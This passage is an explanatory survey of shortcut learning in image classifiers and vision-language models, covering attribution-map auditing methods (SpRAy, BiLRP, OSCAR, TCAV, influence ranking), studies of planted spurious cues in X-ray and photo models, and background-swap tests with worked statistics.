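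The analysis sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four clusters. Maps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other equipment. Maps in the remaining two highlighted the tag, one cluster for upright photographs and one for wide ones. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, they got only one main group, arranged by color and composition. The tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are, but it dominates the maps.

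The horse tag isn't the best evidence that SpRAy finds what people miss, because the researchers already knew about it from individual maps. One horse photograph in five has the tag, so a person who looks at ten random maps has only an 11% chance (0.8^10) of seeing no tagged picture. If a cue appears in one photograph in 100, the chance of missing it rises to 90%.

The more convincing case is a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound model. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded non-square pictures by repeating the pixels at their edges. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue bands at the top and bottom. The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing that the network used these bands, but SpRAy put the affected maps in a separate cluster.

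They checked the finding by changing the strips. Filling them with random noise lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photographs more than any other change did, and plain sky-blue strips raised the score of photographs without aeroplanes. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself, so the strips were only a partial shortcut.

SpRAy compares maps by position, which is probably why the tag formed two clusters. A cue that appeared in a different place in every picture might not form a cluster at all. A person also has to decide what each cluster means, and Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that it often takes knowledge of the subject to tell an artifact from a harmless feature. They also note that the original procedure took a lot of manual work on collections as large as ImageNet, and they developed an extension that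 automates more of it.

### Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels

Both PASCAL VOC classifiers learned from labeled photographs. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, which learns from a very large dataset without task labels. It turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and developers train small classifiers on these lists. If the representation contains a shortcut, every classifier built on it may rely on that shortcut.

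Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts with BiLRP, an extension of LRP (*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). A model trained without labels has no "horse" score to divide up, so BiLRP divides up the similarity between two images, measured as the dot product of their representations. It assigns part of the similarity to each pair of patches, one from each image, and the resulting map shows which parts make the model treat the images as alike.

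The researchers applied it to PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. For pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients, much of the similarity came from text printed on both images. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease. But it gave false alarms on 40% of the COVID-negative images from one of the two data sources and made no mistakes on the other source. That 40% is 10 of only 25 images, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. The maps explain the representation, not the classifier, so the link between the printed text and these errors is an inference.

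The evidence is stronger for CLIP, the general-purpose model from which PubMedCLIP was developed. Using BiLRP, the researchers found that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When they added the logo to every picture in a test on eight types of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.0% with the logo and 85.2% without. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, calls such foundation models a "single point of failure" for the systems built on them.

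The team also tested anomaly detectors, which learn what normal products look like and flag anything different. One simple detector missed 4% of defective products. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, it missed 26%, because it had relied on fine-grained noise that the better method smooths away. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found these effects, at least in some cases, in every anomaly detector it examined, although Kauffmann and colleagues write that they are the first to show that the effects are widespread in unsupervised learning.

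### OSCAR

SpRAy and BiLRP only help if a person can recognize the cue on the map. Anyone can recognize a tag, but neural networks can also tell a patient's sex from a brain scan by features that doctors generally can't identify. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for such cues. An auditor names an attribute that the model might be using, such as sex, and OSCAR compares three models:

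- the audited model (T);
- a model that predicts the suspected attribute (A);
- a reference model that does the same task as the audited one, but learned it from data in which the attribute is balanced, so that it has little reason to use a shortcut (B).

The method computes an attribution map for each model and test image, and divides every map into the same regions. It ranks the regions in each map by importance, then takes each region's median rank across all the images to produce one ranking per model. If the audited model uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's.

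A simple correlation between the two rankings isn't enough, because both might favor the middle of the picture for innocent reasons. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which asks how similar the two rankings are after removing what the reference model's ranking can explain. It fits a straight line that predicts the audited model's ranks from the reference model's, and keeps the errors, e_T. It does the same for the attribute model to get e_A, and correlates the two sets of errors:

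ρ(T, A | B) = Σ e_T(r) × e_A(r) / √(Σ e_T(r)² × Σ e_A(r)²)

The sums run over all regions r. The same quantity can be written with the three ordinary correlations between the rankings:

ρ(T, A | B) = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²) × (1 − r_AB²))

Suppose r_TB is 0.6 and r_AB is 0.5. If r_TA is 0.3, the partial correlation is zero, and the reference model accounts for all of the resemblance. If r_TA is 0.8, the partial correlation is about 0.72, and most of the resemblance remains.

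Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models with planted shortcuts. In one experiment, the audited model classified people as blond or not blond, and its training set had 4,975 blond women and only 25 blond men. The partial correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 for these face photographs and from 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays, and were 0.89 for brain scans. They fell as the researchers made the training data more balanced. But a simple test of whether the model's internal features contained the person's gender gave nearly the same result for the biased and balanced face models, because a model can encode an attribute without relying on it.

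Measuring accuracy in the worst subgroup also exposed these shortcuts, with much less work. OSCAR's main advantage is showing where in the image the evidence is. When the researchers reduced the influence of the regions OSCAR linked to gender and increased that of the task regions, one face model's worst-group accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. Using shuffled maps instead left it at about 21% on average. The same correction raised one chest X-ray model's worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30%, and another's fell slightly.

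### Shortcut groups

OSCAR produces one map for the whole test set, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some of the images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues extended it to individual images in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026). For each image, they calculate how much each region adds to the partial correlation between the audited model and the attribute model. They also make a task map by swapping the roles of the attribute model and the reference model. They then cluster the images by their pairs of maps, usually into eight groups. This is similar to SpRAy, except that the maps separate evidence for the suspected attribute from evidence for the task.

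In one group of face photographs, nine of the ten most typical images were of men, eight showed blond people, and the model got nine wrong. The researchers chose to display the groups with the highest error rates, so this result is not typical. For a fairer test, they used half of the test images to estimate each group's error rate and the other half to check the estimates. In all five datasets, the 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors. An auditor who can inspect only some of the images could start with those.

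The evidence is more mixed on whether the model depends on the regions the maps mark. In one face model, hiding the regions with the most task evidence widened the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups by 42 percentage points. Hiding random regions widened it by 11 points, and hiding the shortcut regions widened it by 1 point. If the model depended on the shortcut regions, hiding them should have narrowed the gap. The researchers suggest that the same information may be available elsewhere in the image, or that hiding regions produces images unlike those the model was trained on. Adjusting the model's internal features worked better. Five rounds narrowed the gap for a chest X-ray model by 20 points, but the first round also strengthened the task regions.

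The maps are also easy to misread, because a bright square may mark a region that neither model uses much. A region scores highly when both models rank it higher than the reference model would predict, but also when both rank it lower, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

### What an auditor needs for the newer methods

As tested, OSCAR and its extension both need white-box access because they use LRP and similar methods, which compute maps from a network's internals. OSCAR could in principle use maps from a black-box method such as LIME, but the auditor would have to run three models on many altered copies of every image. Either way, errors in the maps carry over into the results. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that someone can alter a model to change its maps without changing its predictions, which is a concern if the developer has a stake in the outcome.

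The auditor must also name the suspected attribute in advance and know its value for every image. The 2026 paper tests one attribute at a time. It suggests first using other methods to find groups of images with many errors, then looking for attributes that might explain those errors.

The comparison models also need training data with enough examples of the rare combinations. For the face photographs, the researchers wanted 2,500 images in each subgroup of the balanced set but could find only 1,374 of blond men. They couldn't fully balance the brain scan data either. An outside auditor without the developer's data would probably have more trouble.

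To use OSCAR on the horse classifier, an auditor would have to suspect the tag, record which photographs had it, and find or make enough tagged pictures without horses to train two more models. An auditor who already suspected the tag could test it more quickly by pasting it onto a few pictures of cars and checking whether the classifier labeled them as horses.

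## A test of explanation tools on X-ray models with planted shortcuts

The snow and the horse tag were both visible in the pictures that people examined. But an auditor may not suspect a shortcut, and the pictures at hand may not contain the cue. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanation tools still help in that situation. In its example, an engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and has no reason to suspect that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

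### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand models learned from 12,282 images to recognize five stages of growth, from infancy to after puberty. The knee models learned five grades of arthritis from 5,778 images. In each collection, they added a cue to the training images of one class, the linked class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the letters "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty, so a model could recognize that class without using the bones.

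A model doesn't have to use a planted cue, so the researchers measured its reliance with what they call a spurious score:

S = P( f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here x is an image without the cue, f(x) is the class the model predicts for it, x + c is the same image with the cue added, and j is the linked class. The score is the probability that adding the cue changes the prediction to the linked class, among images the model had put in another class. Suppose a model gives 150 hand X-rays some label other than "pre-puberty". If 135 of them change to "pre-puberty" when the researchers paste in the tag, the score is 0.90. The score is a one-way version of the flip rate, the share of predictions that change when only the suspected cue changes.

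The researchers counted a model as a shortcut model if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as a normal model if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The wide gap between these thresholds separates the two groups clearly, but it excludes models that rely only partly on a cue. A normal model might also have used a cue the researchers hadn't planted.

### Maps, concept tests and influential examples

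The study covered three kinds of explanation tool. The first was the attribution map, in four versions. The simplest, the gradient, measures how much a slight change in each pixel would change the model's output. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative signals as it works backward through the network.

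The second was TCAV, or Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which measures whether a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. To test the hospital tag, an auditor would:

1. Collect images with the tag and images without it.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations in one of its internal layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its weights form a vector, v, that points from "no tag" toward "tag".
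4. For each image of the class in question, calculate whether moving its activations slightly in that direction would raise the class score.

The quantity in the last step is

s(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the list of activations for image x and h is the function that turns activations into the class score. In the original version of TCAV, the result is the share of the class's images for which s(x) is positive. Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept and used a significance test to weed out chance results. Besides the planted cues, they tested concepts that radiologists use to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints, with 325 images for each.

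The third tool ranks the training examples by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how the model's loss, a measure of its error, on a test image t would change if training example i had counted slightly more:

I(t, i) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

∇L(t) and ∇L(i) are the gradients of the loss on the two images with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large negative value means the training example helped the model with the test image. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and used it to calculate the influences. The outputs of the two models had a correlation of 0.87. All three tools need white-box access, and influence ranking also needs the training data, which outside auditors often can't get.

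### Detection, warning and false alarm

For the maps, the researchers measured success with a structural similarity index, which compares two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used it for four comparisons:

- Detection of a known cue compares a shortcut model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
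- Warning about an unknown cue compares the maps of a shortcut model and a normal model for images without the tag. A high value is bad, because the user would see much the same map from both models.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps for tagged images. A high value is again bad.
- A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal tag map. A high value means that the map marks a tag the model ignores.

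These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue (high is bad) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (high is bad) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, ideal map (high is bad) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag when the image contained it and the model used it, but they marked it almost as strongly when the model ignored it. The gradient maps' similarity to the ideal tag map was 0.65 for shortcut models and 0.56 for normal ones. On dog photographs, it was higher for the normal models (0.76, against 0.71). A highlighted tag therefore gives a user little reason to conclude that the model depends on it.

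The row for the unknown cue is harder to interpret. Guided Backprop clearly failed, since its maps for the two models were nearly the same. The other three methods had values below 0.4, so their maps differed considerably. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps give no sign of the shortcut. They may well be right, because two normal models with different random starting points could also produce different maps, and a difference doesn't tell the user which model is defective. But the table has no figure for two normal models, so the numbers alone aren't enough to confirm their conclusion.

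The blurred background was much harder to detect. Even when the researchers knew about it and used blurred images, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.13 to 0.21 for hand X-rays and at most 0.35 in any collection.

TCAV did better in that it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and did not flag them for normal models. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, the score distributions of shortcut and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV can therefore detect the tag only if the user thinks to test for it.

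Influence ranking had a similar limit. If the test image contained the cue, a shortcut model's most influential training examples tended to contain it too, which a user could notice. But a common check on such rankings is whether the influential examples share the test image's class, and shortcut models did better on this check than normal ones. Every training image with the tag came from the linked class, so a model that matched images by their tags appeared to have learned the class well.

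### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential examples. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

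| | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Shortcut model, no hint | Shortcut model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, no tool led participants to reject the shortcut model conclusively. With a hint, only TCAV did, with a median of 2 compared with 4 in the control group.

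Even without the hint, all three tools lowered the median rating for the shortcut model from 4 to 3, and the differences from the control group were statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal model kept its median of 4, so these explanations seem to have made people somewhat more suspicious of the shortcut model specifically. With influential examples, both models got a 3, which suggests general caution. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a median of 3 doesn't show that people had found the shortcut.

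Doctors also have trouble acting on explanations, even ones that show the problem. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, clinicians diagnosed patients with help from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them. The explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians were diagnosing cases described in a survey, not auditing a model, so they had less reason to look for a flaw, but a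 hospital still can't count on its doctors to catch a shortcut that the audit missed.

### A reply that replaced the human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that the earlier measures were hard to interpret. They invented a tool that produced maps of pure noise and tested it on a simple task with a planted stripe. It scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, barely below a perfect tool's 1.000. The measures also use different scales for maps, concepts and influential examples, so they can't be used to tell which kind of tool is best.

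Their alternative is to train a second classifier to guess whether an explanation came from a shortcut model or a normal one. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing would score 0.5, and the noise tool scored 0.512.

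The score comes from information theory. If half of the explanations are from shortcut models, a reader who hasn't seen the explanation has one bit of uncertainty about its source. The average loss of the best possible classifier, in bits, is

loss = 1 − D(P, Q)

where P and Q are the distributions of explanations from shortcut and normal models, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so it measures how much the explanations reveal. The actual classifiers were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

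They tested real tools on two collections of computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the cue:

| | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the scores are above chance. The maps of 3D shapes revealed the shortcut almost every time, even for images that had no cue and belonged to classes not linked to it.

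The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person would notice the shortcut, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanation contained any trace of it. They say in their reply that people could see no obvious signal in many of the maps that the classifier classified so well. The classifier also had an advantage that auditors lack, because it was trained on explanations of 70 models with the same cue. An auditor would have to know the cue already to train those models. A harder test would be to train the classifier on models with one cue and test it on models with another.

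A mathematical result from the same year seems to contradict the reply more directly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at telling whether a model responds to a feature near a given input. The theorem covers methods that are "complete", which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline, such as a black image:

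Σ φ_i = f(x) − f(baseline)

They must also be "linear", which means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. The attributions then depend partly on how the model behaves far from the image. Two models can have the same map even though only one of them reacts to a small change in a watermark.

The theorem and the near-perfect scores are compatible because the theorem concerns the worst case among all the models a neural network could represent, while Cardozo and colleagues used models that came from one training procedure and differed in a known way. A classifier can learn the patterns in such a group of models, but an auditor with one unfamiliar model has no related models to train a classifier on. Bilodeau and colleagues found that querying the model many times can work better than a complex attribution method. The spurious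 score is a test of this kind, and an auditor with black-box access can calculate it for any cue they can add to an image.

### More evidence on false alarms

An experiment in *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) supports the finding that maps often mark a cue the model ignores. The researchers trained models to distinguish cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it did not help tell them apart, and in a third no training image had it. Only the first version produced a shortcut. Those models' AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

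The researchers then used five attribution methods to make importance maps of the same test photographs for every model. The watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, regardless of how the model had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The watermark got the most importance in models trained without watermarks. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model.

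The five methods included two versions of LRP, with the settings used to find the horse tag. This doesn't overturn the horse result, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also removed the tag and pasted it onto other pictures, but the maps alone would have been weak evidence. Clark and colleagues used one network design and default settings, so other models might give better maps. They also didn't measure how much importance the maps gave to the animals themselves.

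*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on TCAV's good record on false alarms. The researchers planted a microscope-lens artifact in images of skin lesions and examined a model that had never seen it in training. They varied how strongly the artifact correlated with melanoma in the audit images. Methods based on concept activation vectors, which TCAV uses, still gave the artifact substantial importance. A linear probe, which tests whether a classifier can read the cue from the model's activations, gave it up to 12% of the total as the correlation grew. The researchers' own method, ICON, gave it less than 1% in the model's last two layers, because it estimates what each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. Auditors who use TCAV should therefore probably avoid test images in which the cue and the class are correlated.

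Developers can also manipulate explanations so that they mislead an auditor.

### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

Several recent methods try to reduce the need for a lucky guess. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a model to distinguish sheep from cows, using training images in which the sheep were marked with a red square. The model often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such sheep, a Grad-CAM map highlighted the animal and gave no hint that the model relied on the square. When they ranked the training images by influence, the top ones were sheep with the square, and maps of those images marked it. This suggests that influence ranking can sometimes expose a cue that the test image lacks, contrary to the 2022 advice to start from an image that contains it. But the auditor still needs the training data.

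Maps of clean images don't always fail either. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a similar demonstration, with a white square planted in the corner of automobile pictures. Grad-CAM's strongest point was in the empty corner for 92% of the clean images, compared with 56% for a simple gradient map. A person might dismiss one such map, but would probably wonder about a whole page of them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a way to average maps over recognizable parts of many images, which detected shortcuts even when only a small fraction of the images contained them. SpRAy also looks for patterns across many maps.

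Concept tests can also check a wider range of concepts. An older method, ACE, cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, but Adebayo and colleagues found that it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tried. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, instead tested about 20,000 common English words as concepts. A separate model, trained on pictures and captions, scores how well each word fits each image. The method then finds a direction for each word in the audited model's activations, as TCAV does, and ranks the words by their effect on the output. With so many words, some would seem important by chance, so they used a much stricter significance threshold.

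The method was tested on pictures of simple shapes, in which a cue pointed to one answer in training and to the opposite answer in the auditor's images. It identified the direction of the cue's effect in 92% of runs, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between words and outputs. It failed for cues about position, such as left and right, which attribution maps handle well. It also needs the model's gradients, so an auditor can't use it directly on a commercial model that only returns answers.

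ICON instead reports how much of the variation in the model's activations the named concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder may mean that the auditor has left out an important cue, or that the model encodes the named concepts in a way that a linear method can't capture.

Even a correct list of the cues a model uses doesn't show which ones are spurious. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) gives the example of an explanation that faithfully reports a model's use of both lung opacity and the markers that technicians place on chest X-rays. The explanation doesn't show that the opacity is a sign of disease and the markers are an artifact.

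## Object recognition tested by changing the background

An auditor could run a counterfactual test, which doesn't depend on attribution maps, by comparing the wolf and husky classifier's predictions for the same husky on snow and on grass. The hard part is making the second picture, because cutting out a dog and pasting it somewhere else changes more than the background.

### The background gap

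Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, designed a test that allows for this. They grouped photographs from ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs per class. Software cut the object out of each photograph, and the researchers removed the worst cutouts by hand. They then pasted every object onto new backgrounds. In one set of pictures, the background came from the object's own class, so a bird might appear in front of another bird's tree. In the other set, it came from a random class, so the bird might appear on a road. The difference in accuracy is the background gap:

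background gap = accuracy on same-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

The same-class pictures are a control for the editing. Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, which can confuse even a model that ignores backgrounds. Both sets contain these marks, so the subtraction removes most of their effect. The results for ResNet-50, a widely used neural network trained on ImageNet, show how much this matters:

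| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% |
| Objects on same-class backgrounds | 82.3% |
| Objects on random-class backgrounds | 76.3% |

Accuracy drops 19.9 percentage points between the originals and the random backgrounds, but 13.9 of those points are lost when the object is moved to another background of its own class. The background gap is the remaining 6.0 points, so an auditor who compared only the originals with the random backgrounds might attribute too much of the drop to the background. If anything, the 6.0-point estimate is too low, because some same-class backgrounds suit the object less well than its own did, and about one random background in nine comes from the right class by chance.

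The study's five ImageNet models had gaps of 6 to 14 points, while five networks trained only on pictures of the nine classes had gaps of 13 to 22 points. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since the networks date from 2020 or earlier. Even then, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have smaller gaps.

The gap is an average, and some backgrounds can be much more misleading than others. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the model return the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made the model classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. An auditor who already has the pasted pictures can rank the backgrounds by how many errors they cause and inspect the worst ones.

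### Counting the changed predictions

Accuracy also hides how many individual predictions changed. Suppose an auditor cuts 200 wolves out of photographs taken on snow, pastes each onto a different patch of snow, and then moves it to grass. The classifier can answer only "wolf" or "husky", and these invented results show how often it is right:

| | Right on grass | Wrong on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Right on snow | 120 | 60 |
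| Wrong on snow | 6 | 14 |

Accuracy falls from 90% on snow to 63% on grass, a net loss of 27 points. The flip rate is higher, at 33%, with 66 of the 200 predictions changing. If 33 had changed in each direction, accuracy would have stayed the same even though the background affected a third of the answers.

McNemar's test checks whether such a net loss could be due to chance. It ignores the 134 predictions that stayed the same and asks whether the other 66 split evenly. With b changes from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is

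(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 6)² / 66 ≈ 44

If changes in both directions were equally likely, the difference between b and c would have a standard deviation of √66, or about 8. The actual difference is 54, between six and seven standard deviations. The test statistic is the square of that number of standard deviations, 44, which is far above the threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. The statistic grows with the number of photographs, so a large value doesn't by itself mean a large effect. The auditor should report it together with the net loss and the flip rate.

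The auditor should also test each class separately. If a model labels any animal on snow as a wolf, moving the animals from snow to grass would make it more accurate on huskies and less accurate on wolves, and in a mixed set the two changes could cancel out.

If no predictions change across 300 independent pairs, the auditor can rule out only flip rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. When the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. Pasting 75 wolves onto four backgrounds each produces 300 pictures but not 300 independent pairs, because a wolf that is easy to recognize will be easy in all four. The result also applies only to the backgrounds in the test, so it is weak evidence about how the model handles others, such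 as a beach.

### Backgrounds that fit less and less well

A comparison of same-class and random backgrounds doesn't show how performance changes as the setting becomes stranger. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models with pasted objects at many levels of mismatch. They needed a number for how unlike two classes are, and took it from ten existing image classifiers. The last layer of such a classifier has a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike to the network tend to have similar lists. For classes i and j with weight lists u_i and u_j, the distance is

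D(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| × |u_j|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. The researchers put the distances from the ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they could then insert objects ranging from closely related to the original object to completely unrelated.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance in every model, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest to the most distant pairs. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position. Natural scenes caused most of the decline, but accuracy rose with distance against some backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings.

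The steady decline also depends on how distance is measured. Bersch and colleagues got a different curve when they used a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings. The decline therefore applies to settings that are unusual as measured by image classifiers, and an auditor who picks backgrounds that seem odd to a person may not see it.

### Vision-language models

The 35 models included CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with text. To use it as a classifier, a developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and CLIP picks the one that best matches the picture. The developer doesn't have to train CLIP on their own pictures, so it can't learn to detect snow from a biased collection of wolf pictures. But CLIP may have learned shortcuts in its original training, and its accuracy fell with distance, as the other models' did.

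Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested two versions of CLIP and a similar model, Google's SigLIP, on Waterbirds, a standard test collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They made four new pictures of each bird, 23,176 in all, keeping its size and position the same. They measured how far the model's margin, the difference between its scores for the two classes, moved when they swapped land for water or the reverse, and when they swapped a scene for another of the same type. The same-type swap controls for the effect of editing the picture.

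When the models chose among the names of 200 bird species, changing the type of background moved the margin 1.67 times as much as swapping in another background of the same type for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 times for the other CLIP and 1.39 times for SigLIP. SigLIP's ratio was below the researchers' threshold of 1.5. The type of background therefore matters, but even replacing one lake with another had 60% to 72% as much effect as changing the type. As expected, all three models became more accurate when birds got their usual background and less accurate when they lost it.

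SigLIP misclassified 6.7% of the birds in its worst subgroup when the descriptions used species names, and 51.2% when they used only "waterbird" and "landbird". In both cases it could leave roughly a tenth of the pictures unclassified. A model that can't reliably tell which birds count as landbirds may rely on the background instead. This probably contributes to the low scores in other tests that use the two-word version, such as the 34.6% accuracy on landbirds over water that *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports for one version of CLIP. An auditor should test the exact descriptions that the deployed system will use.

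Many systems answer only when the model is confident and pass the remaining cases to a person, which can leave some subgroups with fewer answers. When Sahoo and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the models answered about 80% of the pictures, the share answered was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the least-answered subgroup than overall. An auditor who counts errors only among the answered pictures would miss this difference. A different confidence score reduced it to between 4 and 6 points on Waterbirds but led to more errors overall. On another collection, that score did worse than the first.

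The evidence about the use of backgrounds is less clear for newer vision-language models, which can answer open questions about a picture. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and an object detector to sort real photographs by how clearly they showed each one. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, recognized objects in 88.0% of photographs with the associated item and 67.6% of those without it. Meta's Llama 3.2 recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places. It was also seven times as likely to report a hydrant that wasn't there if the picture showed a street. These differences may overstate the effect of context, because *SpurLens* kept the associated item with the largest gap for each object, and a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or harder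 to see.

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest large commercial model in these tests. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked it whether certain objects were present in ordinary photographs. It scored 100 on 50 questions about objects that were present and suited the scene, or that were absent and would have looked out of place. When the researchers asked about objects in the same photographs that were present but unexpected, or absent but plausible, its score fell to about 61, and three open models did about equally badly. On 2,000 such questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. This is strong evidence that the second kind of question is harder, but weaker evidence about backgrounds, because the researchers changed the questions and not the pictures. A baseball bat in a player's hands may be easier to see than a vehicle behind the field, whatever the setting.

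Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading cues of every kind, including backgrounds, such as a lake that makes a dry person seem wet. OpenAI's o3 answered 29.0% of their 124 original questions correctly, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions from the same sources and 40.7% expected from random guessing on the original questions. But the researchers had chosen the original questions from those that GPT-4o got wrong, so o3, a related model, was likely to do badly. On newly generated pictures with the same cues, o3 scored 50.0%. About 70% of the cues were prominent objects or objects that usually appear together, and only some of the rest were backgrounds.

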